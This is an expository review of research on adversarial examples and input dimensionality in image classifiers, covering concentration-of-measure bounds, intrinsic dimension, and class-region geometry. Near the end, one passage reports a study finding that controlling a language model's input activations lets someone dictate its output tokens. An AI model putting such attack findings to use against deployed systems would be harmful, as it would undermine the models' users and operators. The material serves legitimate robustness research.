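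The theorem is also weak for L-infinity attacks. One example is a classifier that only tests whether the first value of each input is above 0.5. If the inputs fill the cube evenly, an attacker with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 can change the answer for about 6% of them, however many values each input has.

Shafahi and colleagues prove a separate bound for attacks that change only a few inputs, but by any amount. With *U* = 1 and 3,072 inputs, changing 128 of them is enough to fool any classifier on at least 99% of examples, including those it already gets wrong.

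### When rare errors are close to every input

Another group of theorems starts from the errors a classifier already makes. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018; often cited as *Adversarial Spheres*) studied data for which the correct answer was known for every possible input. Each input was a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task was to identify which sphere it was on.

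A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million test points. But a gradient attack that kept each point on its own sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In spaces of fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

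Gilmer and colleagues prove that any classifier with accuracy *p* on the inner sphere has an average distance to the nearest error of at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt d},$$

where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability *p*. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% limits the average distance to about 0.10. Doubling this limit requires an error rate of about one in 600,000. Three quite different networks all came close to the limit for their error rates, so changing the architecture would have helped little without reducing errors.

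This theorem assumes that the data cover the sphere evenly and that the classifier makes some errors, so it does not apply to a perfect classifier. Gilmer and colleagues trained such a classifier, a "quadratic network" that learns a set of axes, computes a weighted sum of the squared coordinates along them, and compares the sum with a threshold of 1. The network is perfect if all 500 weights lie between 0.59 and 1. When trained on an unlimited supply of points, it learned weights in this range and had no adversarial examples.

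With only a million training points, the same network again made no errors on 20 million test points, but more than half of its weights were outside the correct range. A random point has some of its length along every axis, so the errors from weights that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker can turn the point towards an axis whose weight is wrong, so that the other errors no longer cancel that one.

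*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a different method, based on distances between points, can solve the two-sphere task almost perfectly, even under attack, with a modest amount of training data. Two random points are almost always about 1.41 apart on the inner sphere and about 1.84 apart on the outer one. High-dimensional geometry makes these distances predictable, so here it makes it easier to defend against attacks.

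*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the argument about errors to any data distribution with concentration of measure. It assumes a fixed probability of error and counts an attack as successful only if the model's answer is wrong for the changed input. For example, if data were spread evenly through a unit cube, an error rate of 1% would put at least 99% of points within an L2 distance of 1.86 of an error. With 3,072 inputs, this distance is a typical change of 8.5/255 per value.

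The assumption of concentration certainly holds for copies of a photograph with random normal noise added to every pixel value. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per value and a classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, at least half of the copies lie within a distance of 0.23 of an image it gets wrong. The noise itself has a length of about 5.5 for an image with 3,072 values.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compares this kind of prediction with real networks. In one example, the calculation put the nearest error 0.081 away, and an attack found one at 0.159. In another, the figures were 0.246 and 0.189. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training improved robustness to small changes mainly by reducing errors on noisy images. Adversarial examples and errors under noise therefore seem closely related, but the theorem applies to the noisy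 copies and doesn't prove that clean photographs are vulnerable.

### Images from a smooth generator

A more realistic assumption is that images come from a generator, a function that turns a short list of random numbers into a picture. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that the list contains *k* independent normal values and that the generator is smooth, so that a small change to the list changes the picture only slightly. Let *L* be the largest change in the picture per unit of change in the list. If no class makes up more than half of the images, the share with an adversarial example within a distance η is at least

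$$1-\sqrt{\pi/2}\;e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}.$$

With η = 2*L*, this is 83%. The changed pictures also come from the generator, so real data could include them.

If the pictures are scaled to have the same average length as the lists, and *L* = 1, a change of 2 is about 20% of a typical picture's length when *k* = 100, but only 2% when *k* = 10,000. The percentage depends on *k*, the number of random values behind a picture, which can be far smaller than its number of pixels.

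The theorem also helps explain why attacks transfer between models. If two classifiers disagree on at most 2% of pictures, a single change within the same distance fools both on at least 79% of them, provided that each class makes up somewhat less than half of the pictures.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the bound with image generators that took 100 random values as input. For CIFAR-10, the bound implied that an attacker could fool any classifier on a quarter of the pictures by changing each one by at most 10% of its length as a vector of pixel values. Changes of only 0.2% were enough to fool an adversarially trained network. For pictures of house numbers, the bound was 36%, and changes of 1.4% were enough to fool the most robust of three networks.

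Real networks were about 25 to 50 times as fragile as the bounds required. Part of the gap may come from a cautious estimate of the generator's smoothness. When the researchers measured changes to the random values instead of the pixels, where smoothness doesn't matter, the gap was only about two- to sixfold.

The theorem also applies to people, since a person who labels pictures is a classifier. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if small changes can't fool people, a very smooth generator with very many random values can't describe natural images. A generator that uses a separate function for each class needn't be smooth across classes, so the bound may not apply to it.

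### Is the number of inputs to blame?

Shafahi and colleagues argue that high dimensionality does not by itself make adversarial examples inevitable. They consider MNIST digits enlarged by copying each pixel into a *b* by *b* block, much as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs. They prove that if every classifier of the original digits is vulnerable to L2 changes of length ε, every classifier of the enlarged digits is equally vulnerable to changes of length *bε*, and vice versa. The typical change per pixel is the same in both cases.

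Averaging again explains this, because a robust classifier of the original digits can classify enlarged ones if it first averages each block of pixels, which shrinks an attack of length *bε* to at most ε.

In their experiments, larger images made networks more vulnerable only under ordinary training, as with the enlarged photographs. With adversarial training, the L2 change needed to fool a network roughly doubled each time the image width doubled, from 28 to 56 pixels and then to 112.

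Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits enlarged to 56 pixels a side, which have 3,136 inputs, with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. Both tasks have ten classes. Networks trained on the photographs were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs, which spreads each class over more of the cube and lowers *U*. The number of inputs can't explain the difference, because it is nearly the same for both tasks. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of *U*, because digits and photographs differ in many other ways.

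Classifiers can also be much more robust on real digits than on evenly spread data. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of MNIST digits by placing all the errors at one end of the direction in which digits vary most. The average distance from a digit to this set was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3, so the geometry of the digits doesn't force errors to be that close.

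Researchers later searched for such sets systematically. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) describes the problem as finding a set that has at least a given probability and whose surroundings contain as little of the data as possible. The answer gives an upper limit on the robustness of any classifier with an error rate equal to that probability. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimated this limit from samples of real data and concluded that concentration of measure isn't the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

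One version of this objection is that if images lie on a thin surface inside the cube, their density is infinite and the bound of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing. In reply, defenders of inevitability suggest adding a little random noise to every pixel, which gives the data a positive volume and a finite density.

A finite density can still be enormous. Suppose that 1,000 of 3,072 values never vary, like the black corners of an MNIST digit, and that the noise spreads each of them over a range of 2/255. *U* is then at least 127¹⁰⁰⁰, and the bound guarantees nothing until ε is about 39, where the longest possible distance in the cube is 55.

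### When can a robust classifier exist?

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have nearly all its members in an exponentially small volume. If the classes are equally common, this is true of every class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call such classes "localised", which avoids confusion with concentration of measure.

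The proof uses the fact that almost all the volume of a high-dimensional shape is near its surface. An input is safe from an attack of length ε if it is at least ε inside the classifier's region for its class. In 3,072 dimensions, shrinking a ball's radius from 1 to 0.99 leaves only 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume, so any class that fits inside the smaller ball is confined to that tiny fraction of the original ball's volume.

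A classifier can also be trivially robust. If 95% of the pictures show dogs and 5% show cats, a model that always answers "dog" has an adversarial risk of 5%, however much an attacker is allowed to alter the pictures.

Localisation alone doesn't guarantee robustness, because two classes could occupy the same small volume. Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition. Each class must lie almost entirely outside the other classes' small volumes, even after those volumes expand by 2ε in every direction. A robust classifier then exists, which assigns to each class every point within ε of that class's small volume, apart from a few overlaps.

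They illustrate this with two classes on a high-dimensional sphere. The first class lies within 0.1 of a point *P*, and its distances from *P* are spread evenly over that range, so its density rises without limit towards *P*. The second class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. A flat boundary at a distance of 0.1 from *P* separates them. An attack of length 0.01 can fool this classifier on only 10% of the first class, and nearly all of the second class is far from the boundary. If the classes are equally common, the total risk is about 5%, whatever the number of dimensions.

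This example doesn't contradict the bound for spread-out data, because the example's peak density is infinite. The example also doesn't show how to find a robust classifier for photographs. Pal and colleagues prove only that a robust classifier exists under their conditions, and training may fail to find it.

### How much of the cube do images occupy?

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localisation on their three datasets. For each class, they fitted a box around the images, with its sides along the directions in which the images vary. They then calculated

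$$\lambda=-\frac{\ln(\text{volume of the box})}{d}.$$

A typical side of the box has length *e*<sup>−λ</sup>. When λ = 1.53, a typical side is 0.22, compared with 1 for the whole cube. The table gives the average for the separate classes and the value for a box around images from the entire dataset.

| Dataset | Box around | 32 pixels | 48 pixels | 64 pixels | 96 pixels |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
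| VegSeed | One class | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| VegSeed | All images | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | One class | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| Food-30 | All images | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | One class | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| ResynthDB | All images | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

The values of λ rise with resolution on every dataset, so the box's volume shrinks faster than exponentially as the number of inputs, *d*, grows. A class inside the box has a peak density of at least 1 divided by that volume, or *e*<sup>λ*d*</sup>. The bound of Shafahi and colleagues is therefore informative only if the mean squared change is above about λ/π.

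For Food-30 at 64 pixels, the bound λ/π is 0.49. The most robust network for these images failed at 0.000316, less than 1/1,500 of that. A mean squared change of at most 0.25 is enough to turn any image plain grey, so the bound guarantees success only for attacks larger than one that erases the picture.

One weakness of the measurement is the small number of original photographs. The researchers had only 500 per class for Food-30 and 300 for VegSeed, so they made about 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering them. The box shows how much these altered copies vary, and a full range of food photographs could vary more.

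The sample also becomes small relative to the number of dimensions, which rises from 3,072 at 32 pixels to 27,648 at 96 pixels while the number of images stays at about 30,000. Having too few images makes the narrowest sides of a box look narrower than they are, which could account for some of the rise in λ.

Correcting these flaws is unlikely to make the bound informative about the attack on Food-30. For that, λ would have to be about 0.001 instead of 1.53, and a typical side of the box would have to cover 99.9% of the range from 0 to 1. Real photographs don't vary that freely, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values.

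The measurement is much weaker evidence that robust classifiers exist. On Food-30 at 64 pixels, a typical side of a class's box is about 76% as long as a side of the box around all the images. Much of the localisation therefore reflects what photographs have in common rather than differences between foods. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues didn't test whether the classes are far enough apart to meet the separation condition, which they consider generally intractable for real images.

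Even so, the theorem for spread-out data can't explain why their networks became easier to fool per pixel as resolution rose.

### Does a chosen wrong answer cost more?

A targeted attack has to reach the region of one particular wrong answer, which may fill much less than half the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions this costs little extra in high dimensions. Suppose that the classifier gives every answer at least a share *V* of the cube, and that *V* doesn't shrink as the number of inputs grows. An attacker can then compensate for the small target by adding an L2 length of about

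$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V)}{\pi}}.$$

For *V* = 1%, the extra length is 1.21 for any number of inputs. An untargeted attack with a typical change of 8/255 per value has an L2 length of 1.74 for 3,072 inputs and 21.7 for 480,000. Adding 1.21 to that length multiplies the mean squared change by 2.9 for 3,072 inputs but by only 1.11 for 480,000.

The theorem also assumes a limit on the peak density of each class, and the localisation measurements are evidence against this. The assumption about *V* is doubtful too. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that an accurate classifier must give each class a substantial part of the cube. But if real images occupy only a minute part of it, a classifier can be accurate on all of them while giving some classes almost no volume, for instance by assigning nearly all random static to a single class.

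In their experiments, attacks aimed at the hardest target class on Food-30 required 5.5 times the mean squared change of an untargeted attack at 64 pixels and 4.4 times at 400 pixels. This drop is consistent with the theorem, but the theorem's assumptions are in doubt, so it may not explain the drop.

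## Which dimension matters: the input's, the data's or the model's?

The theorems about evenly spread data depend on the number of values in each input, but "high-dimensional" can also describe the data or the model. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values (its ambient dimension), but real photographs of one class vary in only about 20 independent directions (their intrinsic dimension). The inputs that an ordinary network confidently classifies as cats vary in nearly all 3,072 directions. Researchers have proposed each of these three dimensions, and the gap between the ambient and intrinsic dimensions, as the reason networks are easy to fool.

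### Estimating intrinsic dimension

The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates intrinsic dimension from the distances between data points. For each image, it divides the distance to the second-nearest image by the distance to the nearest one. Suppose that images are spread evenly over a surface of *d* dimensions, at least locally. The nearest image is then equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball that reaches to the second-nearest. A ball with a radius μ times smaller has μ<sup>*d*</sup> times less volume, so

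$$\Pr(\text{ratio}>\mu)=\mu^{-d}.$$

Half of the ratios are above 2 on a line, above 1.41 on a plane and above 1.035 in 20 dimensions. The method chooses the *d* that best fits the observed ratios. If half of them were above 1.05, *d* would be about 14. The number of images needed for a good estimate grows exponentially with *d*, and with too few images the estimate is too low.

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, found that this method gave unreasonable values for some images. They instead used a maximum-likelihood estimate, which compares the distance to the *k*th nearest neighbour with the distances to all the nearer ones. To test it, they generated pictures of dogs with all but ten of the image generator's 128 random inputs fixed, so the pictures could have at most ten intrinsic dimensions. The estimates were close to ten.

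The table gives their estimates for real images, which depend on the choice of *k*.

| Dataset | Values per image | Intrinsic dimension, *k* = 3 | Intrinsic dimension, *k* = 20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 | 13 |
| SVHN | 3,072 | 9 | 19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 | 26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 | 43 |

ImageNet's higher values don't come only from its larger images. When Pope and colleagues resized the images in all four datasets to 32 by 32 pixels and took two classes at a time, the datasets stayed in the same order.

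These numbers are rough. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) reports 14.9 for MNIST and 31.7 for CIFAR-10, using the two-nearest-neighbour method. A third method, which looks for the main straight directions among neighbouring images, gave 38 for MNIST and only 9 for CIFAR-10, reversing the order. All the methods put the intrinsic dimension far below the ambient dimension, but they are less reliable for ranking datasets.

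### Does a higher intrinsic dimension make models easier to fool?

In *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2016) used local intrinsic dimension to prove a result for one-nearest-neighbour classifiers. Local intrinsic dimension measures how quickly the amount of data around an input grows with distance. If doubling a small radius multiplies the amount of data inside it by 2<sup>*m*</sup>, the local dimension is *m*.

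To fool a nearest-neighbour classifier, an attacker can pick a training example with a different label and move the input straight towards it. Suppose this target is the input's *k*th-nearest neighbour. In the limit of a very large training set, the target is expected to become the nearest neighbour once the input has moved a fraction

$$\delta = 1-(2k)^{-2/m}$$

of the way, provided that this fraction is below one half. For the tenth-nearest neighbour, the fraction is 37% at a local dimension of 13, 21% at 26 and 13% at 43 (the higher estimates by Pope and colleagues for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet).

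A later paper, *High intrinsic dimensionality facilitates adversarial attack* (2021), extended the theory to retrieval, such as searching a collection for similar images. According to *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality* (2020), as the local dimension rises, the necessary change, relative to the distance involved, gets smaller on average and varies less from case to case.

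The change in these results is measured as a fraction of the distance between examples. If examples lie farther apart in data with a higher intrinsic dimension, a smaller fraction may not be a smaller absolute change. The proof is also limited to nearest neighbours and doesn't cover neural networks.

Some evidence from neural networks fits the idea. When Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits to about as many values as CIFAR-10 photographs, networks trained on the photographs were still much easier to fool. Enlarging the digits by copying pixels multiplies all the distances between them by the same factor, so neighbour-based estimates of their intrinsic dimension don't change. By those estimates, the photographs have about twice the intrinsic dimension of the digits. But digits and photographs also differ in many other ways.

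Intrinsic dimension can't explain why the same photographs become easier to attack at higher resolution, because it barely changes with resolution. Haldar and colleagues measured it for ImageNet photographs of dogs and churches. Between 64 and 320 pixels a side, the number of input values per image rose 25-fold, from 12,288 to 307,200, while the two-nearest-neighbour estimate of intrinsic dimension rose only from 28.9 to 31.3.

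### Directions in which the data never vary

When the ambient dimension is much larger than the intrinsic dimension, there are many directions in which the training data don't vary. The data then provide little or no information about how the model's score should change in those directions.

Suppose all the training points lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, so *x*₂ is always 0, and the correct label is positive when *x*₁ is above 0. A linear model with the score *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ classifies every point correctly if *w*₁ is positive, whatever *w*₂ is. Because *x*₂ is always 0, *w*₂ doesn't affect the training loss, so ordinary training leaves it at its random starting value.

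If the weights end up as 1 and 3, the point (0.6, 0) has a score of 0.6. To bring the score to zero, an attacker who stays on the line has to lower *x*₁ by 0.6, which moves the point to the true boundary between the classes. An attacker who leaves the line only has to lower *x*₂ by 0.2, and the correct label is still positive.

More training can reduce this weakness. With a logistic loss, training can keep lowering the loss by increasing *w*₁. If *w*₁ reaches 30 while *w*₂ stays at 3, an attacker has to lower *x*₂ by 6. A penalty on large weights would also shrink *w*₂, which isn't needed to fit any training example. Melamed and colleagues had proposed leftover starting weights as a cause of adversarial examples. Haldar and colleagues argue that, because longer training and weight penalties reduce the effect of these weights, they can't be the main explanation for adversarial examples in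 fully trained networks.

Their explanation is that the data contain several clusters, each slightly displaced in the otherwise unused directions. The displacement is constant within a cluster but differs between clusters, so a network can use it to recognise the classes.

A linear model shows how this can help an attacker. Suppose that one input value is 0.5 for positive cases and −0.5 for negative ones, and that it alone determines the correct label. Another *g* values are each 1/√*g* for positive cases and −1/√*g* for negative ones. The separating line with the widest margin weights each input in proportion to its value in positive cases. With weights of 0.5 and 1/√*g*, a positive case scores 0.25 + 1 = 1.25.

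If an attacker lowers only the extra values, each by *a*, the score falls by *a*√*g*. The attack succeeds once *a* exceeds 1.25/√*g*, which is 0.125 with 100 extra values and 0.0125 with 10,000. The L2 length of the change is 1.25 in both cases.

Haldar and colleagues prove a similar result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained to convergence on clusters whose centres are nearly at right angles to one another. With high probability, such a network is correct on new points from the clusters but has adversarial examples in directions in which the data don't vary. As the gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension grows, the upper bound on the L2 change needed to cause an error levels off, while the upper bound on the L-infinity change falls towards zero. The L-infinity bound doesn't fall to zero for changes along the directions in which the data vary.

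### Evidence for the gap

Haldar and colleagues added unused directions to real images by putting a plain grey border around MNIST digits. A border three pixels wide increases the number of values from 784 to 1,156 without changing the distances between images. Convolutional networks trained on images with wider borders were easier to fool. The L2 change needed to fool them fell at first and then levelled off, as the theory predicts. Wider borders also made networks more vulnerable to L-infinity attacks on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images of the same size.

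In a simulation with 100 intrinsic dimensions, unrestricted attacks moved increasingly into the unused directions as the ambient dimension rose. Starting with smaller weights or penalizing large ones improved robustness only slightly, which supports the argument that leftover starting weights aren't the main cause of the vulnerability.

The researchers also trained ResNet-18 networks on the dog and church photographs at three resolutions. All were about 99% accurate, but those trained at higher resolutions were more vulnerable to L-infinity attacks. This test can't show whether the vulnerability depends on the gap or the ambient dimension, because the two are almost equal. With an intrinsic dimension of about 30, the gap is 12,258 for images with 12,288 values and 307,170 for images with 307,200. The result also follows from the general √*d* argument, which doesn't involve unused directions.

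A better test is to vary the intrinsic dimension and keep the ambient dimension fixed. Haldar and colleagues did this in a simulation with 2,000 input values and found that models became more robust as the intrinsic dimension rose. This result supports the gap explanation and appears to contradict the idea that a higher intrinsic dimension is harmful. But the cluster centres in their simulated data also moved farther apart as the intrinsic dimension rose, which by itself would make the classes harder to confuse.

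Adversarial examples can occur without a gap between the input's dimension and the data's. In the two-sphere experiment by Gilmer and colleagues, the data lay on spheres of 499 dimensions in a space of 500, so the gap was only one, and the attack found errors without leaving the spheres.

Where unused directions contribute, adversarial training should help, because the attacked training images vary in every direction. Haldar and colleagues suggest this is one reason it works. This variation would also help explain why adversarial training needs so much data, since the network has to learn from examples that vary in thousands of directions instead of a few dozen.

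### Limiting the number of values an attacker can change

Networks built for different image sizes also differ in other ways, including their weights. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) kept the network and the images the same and varied only the number of dimensions the attacker could change. For each image, they chose a random subset of the input values, or a random set of directions, and ran a gradient attack restricted to it. They tested a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

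If the attacker controls *s* of the *d* dimensions and has a budget of ε, the success rate depends almost entirely on one number:

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^{1/q}.$$

The exponent depends on the norm that limits the attack. For L-infinity attacks, *q* is 1, so the effective budget is proportional to the share of dimensions. For L2 attacks, *q* is 2, so it is proportional to the square root of that share.

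If an attacker can change only 50 of a model's 500 inputs, an L-infinity budget of 0.01 on those 50 is about as effective as one of 0.001 on all 500. An L2 budget of 0.01 on the 50 is about as effective as one of 0.0032 on all 500.

A linear model behaves the same way. The strength of an L-infinity attack is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights on the inputs it can change, so an attack limited to a random tenth of the inputs has, on average, a tenth of the full strength. The strength of an L2 attack is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so the same limit leaves about the square root of a tenth, or 32%, of the full strength.

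An L-infinity attack's power increases more when the attacker controls more inputs of one network than when the network itself has more inputs. A network for larger images starts training with smaller weights, so the attack's power grows only as √*d*, where *d* is the number of inputs. Within a single network the weights are fixed, so the attack's power grows in proportion to the number of inputs the attacker controls.

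Godfrey and colleagues found that attacks became much less successful only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the input dimensions. According to their formula, this threshold depends on the attacker's L-infinity budget. An attack with a far larger budget than necessary can still succeed after losing control of most of them, but one with barely enough fails if it loses many.

The formula works less well for attacks with an L1 budget. The best L1 attack on a linear model puts the whole change into the input with the largest weight, and a random subset might not include an input with a large weight.

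The results also apply only when the inputs to be changed are chosen at random. An attacker who can choose which pixels to change may need far fewer. If outsiders control 50 of a model's 500 inputs, its designer should check whether the model relies on those 50 more than on the rest.

The data and the network stayed the same, so neither the intrinsic dimension nor the gap can explain these differences in success. The experiments are good evidence that the number of values an attacker controls matters in its own right, and that networks respond to small changes much as linear models do.

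### The region a model assigns to a class

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that the dimension to reduce is that of the region a network assigns to a class, rather than that of the input or the data. They define this region as all inputs to which the network gives the class a probability above 90%, whether or not they look like members of the class.

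To collect samples from the region, they start with an image of random static and change it in small steps that raise the network's confidence in a class such as "cat". After each step, they reset any pixel value outside the allowed range to the nearest limit. They stop when the confidence passes 90%, and repeat the process from up to a million starting images.

They then measure how many directions the samples vary in with the participation ratio,

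$$d_{\text{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where λ<sub>*j*</sub> is the variance of the samples along their *j*th principal direction. If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3. If the three variances are 8, 1 and 1, it is 10²/66, or about 1.5, because one direction accounts for most of the variation.

| Network and input | Values per input | Participation ratio, network's region | Participation ratio, real images of a class |
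|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, photographs of rooms and other scenes | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates at least 500 dimensions for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for real images. The estimate for the network is only a lower bound, because even a million samples are too few for a region with so many dimensions.

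The tests on ImageNet used a different threshold, a minimum probability of 80%. For CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a text description, Salvatore and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.6. Ordinary photographs typically score about 0.3 with a simple description, so the region contains few, if any, of the photographs that CLIP would normally match with that description. A string of random letters produced a region with about as many dimensions as a real description.

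### How a region's dimension affects distance

Salvatore and colleagues use an ellipsoid to show why a region with more dimensions should be closer to an arbitrary input. The ellipsoid has *d* dimensions, lies in a cube of *D* dimensions, and has its centre at a random point. The expected squared L2 distance from another random point to the ellipsoid is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\;\sqrt{d/6}-R\Big\}^2,$$

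where *R* is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii.

Two random values between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. In each of the *D* − *d* directions where the ellipsoid has no extent, the distance can't be smaller than the difference from the centre, which gives the first term. In the other *d* directions, the random point is typically √(*d*/6) from the centre and the ellipsoid covers about *R* of that, so the second term is the square of the remaining distance.

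For radii spread evenly between 6 and 30, as in their simulation, *R* is about 19.3. With *D* = 3,072, the formula gives the following values.

| Dimensions of the ellipsoid | First term | Second term | Squared distance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 509 | 0 | 509 |
| 250 | 470 | 0 | 470 |
| 2,000 | 179 | 0 | 179 |
| 3,060 | 2 | 11 | 13 |
| 3,072 | 0 | 11 | 11 |

Salvatore and colleagues report a squared distance of about 50 for a full-dimensional ellipsoid. The formula gives a lower figure because it assumes a sphere of radius *R* and ignores the ellipsoid's short axes.

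A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7.1, whereas an L-infinity attack with a budget of 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of at most 1.74. The ellipsoid therefore shows why more dimensions should bring a region closer, but it doesn't by itself predict attacks as small as those that fool real networks.

### Does reducing the region make a network robust?

If the argument is right, more robust networks should have regions with fewer dimensions that lie farther from a random input. Salvatore and colleagues found both patterns in 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. Searches that started from random static covered an average squared distance of about 600 to reach the regions with the fewest dimensions, and close to zero to reach those with the most. Distances from real photographs were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern. A smaller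 set of ImageNet networks gave similar results.

Samples from most regions look like static to a person, but some samples from the few regions with the lowest dimensions are recognisable. For a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the regions for horse, dog and deer had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80, and each produced a recognisable animal.

The evidence is a correlation, and none of the networks had been trained specifically to reduce the dimension of its regions. Adversarial training may improve robustness in some other way and lower the dimension of the regions as a side effect. A direct test would train networks to have lower-dimensional regions and check whether they become more robust. One of the 18 networks was fairly robust, with a robust accuracy of 43.21%, even though its regions had many dimensions, with participation ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs.

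The samples also depend on where the search starts. Random static varies equally in all 3,072 directions, and by the formula above, a million such images would have a measured participation ratio of about 3,063. The ordinary network's figure of 3,060 is therefore almost what the starting images alone would give. It still means that the search could reach the "cat" region from nearly any static image with very little change. But it doesn't describe the parts of the region that the search rarely reaches, and the participation ratio partly measures how far the search had to move.

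The 90% threshold is another difficulty because robust networks typically have a confidence of only 60% to 70% on CIFAR-10 photographs they classify correctly, so their regions leave out many ordinary photographs. Temperature scaling would change which inputs pass the threshold without changing the networks' answers or how easily an attacker can change them. Part of the difference between ordinary and robust networks could therefore come from their confidence rather than where their decision boundaries lie.

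Finally, a low participation ratio doesn't mean that a region is as thin as the surface on which real images lie. A network's confidence changes continuously, so any input above 90% can change slightly in every direction and stay above 90%. In the strict geometric sense, the region of every such network has all 3,072 dimensions. What differs is how evenly the samples spread across them. (By contrast, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the volume around real images, which says nothing about how much space a network assigns to each class.)

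### The number of outputs

An image classifier has many more inputs than outputs. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, while choosing one of 1,000 classes takes only about 10 bits. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) proposes that this mismatch between input and output dimensions is a main cause of adversarial vulnerability.

With language models, researchers can vary the size of both the input and the output. These models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each input token internally as a list of numbers called activations. In December 2023, Fort reported that the number of output tokens someone could dictate exactly grew in proportion to the number of input tokens whose activations they controlled.

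The activations of one input token were enough to determine about 24 output tokens in the smallest model of the Pythia family, which uses 512 numbers per token, and about 128 in a model that uses 2,048. Controlling one bit of output took 15 to 25 bits of input across five Pythia models, a fairly stable range, but 49 bits in Phi-1, a model from Microsoft. If only the dimension mismatch mattered, this number should be the same for every model.

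These models had at most 2.8 billion weights, so the ratios may not hold for much larger ones. The measurement is also of how many values someone controls, rather than how small a change can be, so it supports a link between dimension and control more directly than it explains why tiny changes fool image classifiers.

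## How do more inputs affect data needs, unfamiliar cases and long texts?

Even when no one attacks a model, a large number of inputs can increase the training data and network size that a task needs, and it changes how a system can recognise unfamiliar cases. For a language model, more inputs means a longer text, which can make its answers less reliable even when the question stays the same.

### Why robust accuracy needs more examples

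*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analysed a task with two classes and *d* input values. Each value equals a fixed mean plus random normal noise, and the means have opposite signs in the two classes. No single value reliably indicates the class, but all of them together identify it well.

Suppose each example has 10,000 values, the class mean of each value is either 1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 6. A learner with a single positive example can use that example's values as the weights of a linear model. On a new positive case, the score averages 10,000 and has a standard deviation of about 3,700. The score is above zero in about 99.7% of cases, so one example is enough for ordinary accuracy.

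But the weights are mostly noise. Their absolute values add up to about 48,500, so an attacker who can change each input by up to 0.25 can lower the score by about 12,100. This attack succeeds in about 72% of cases. If the weights were the true class means, the same attack would lower the score by only 2,500 and would almost never succeed. A robust classifier therefore exists, but one example isn't enough to find it.

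Averaging several examples reduces the noise in the weights. With four examples, the standard deviation of the noise falls from 6 to 3, and the attack fools the model in only about 3% of cases.

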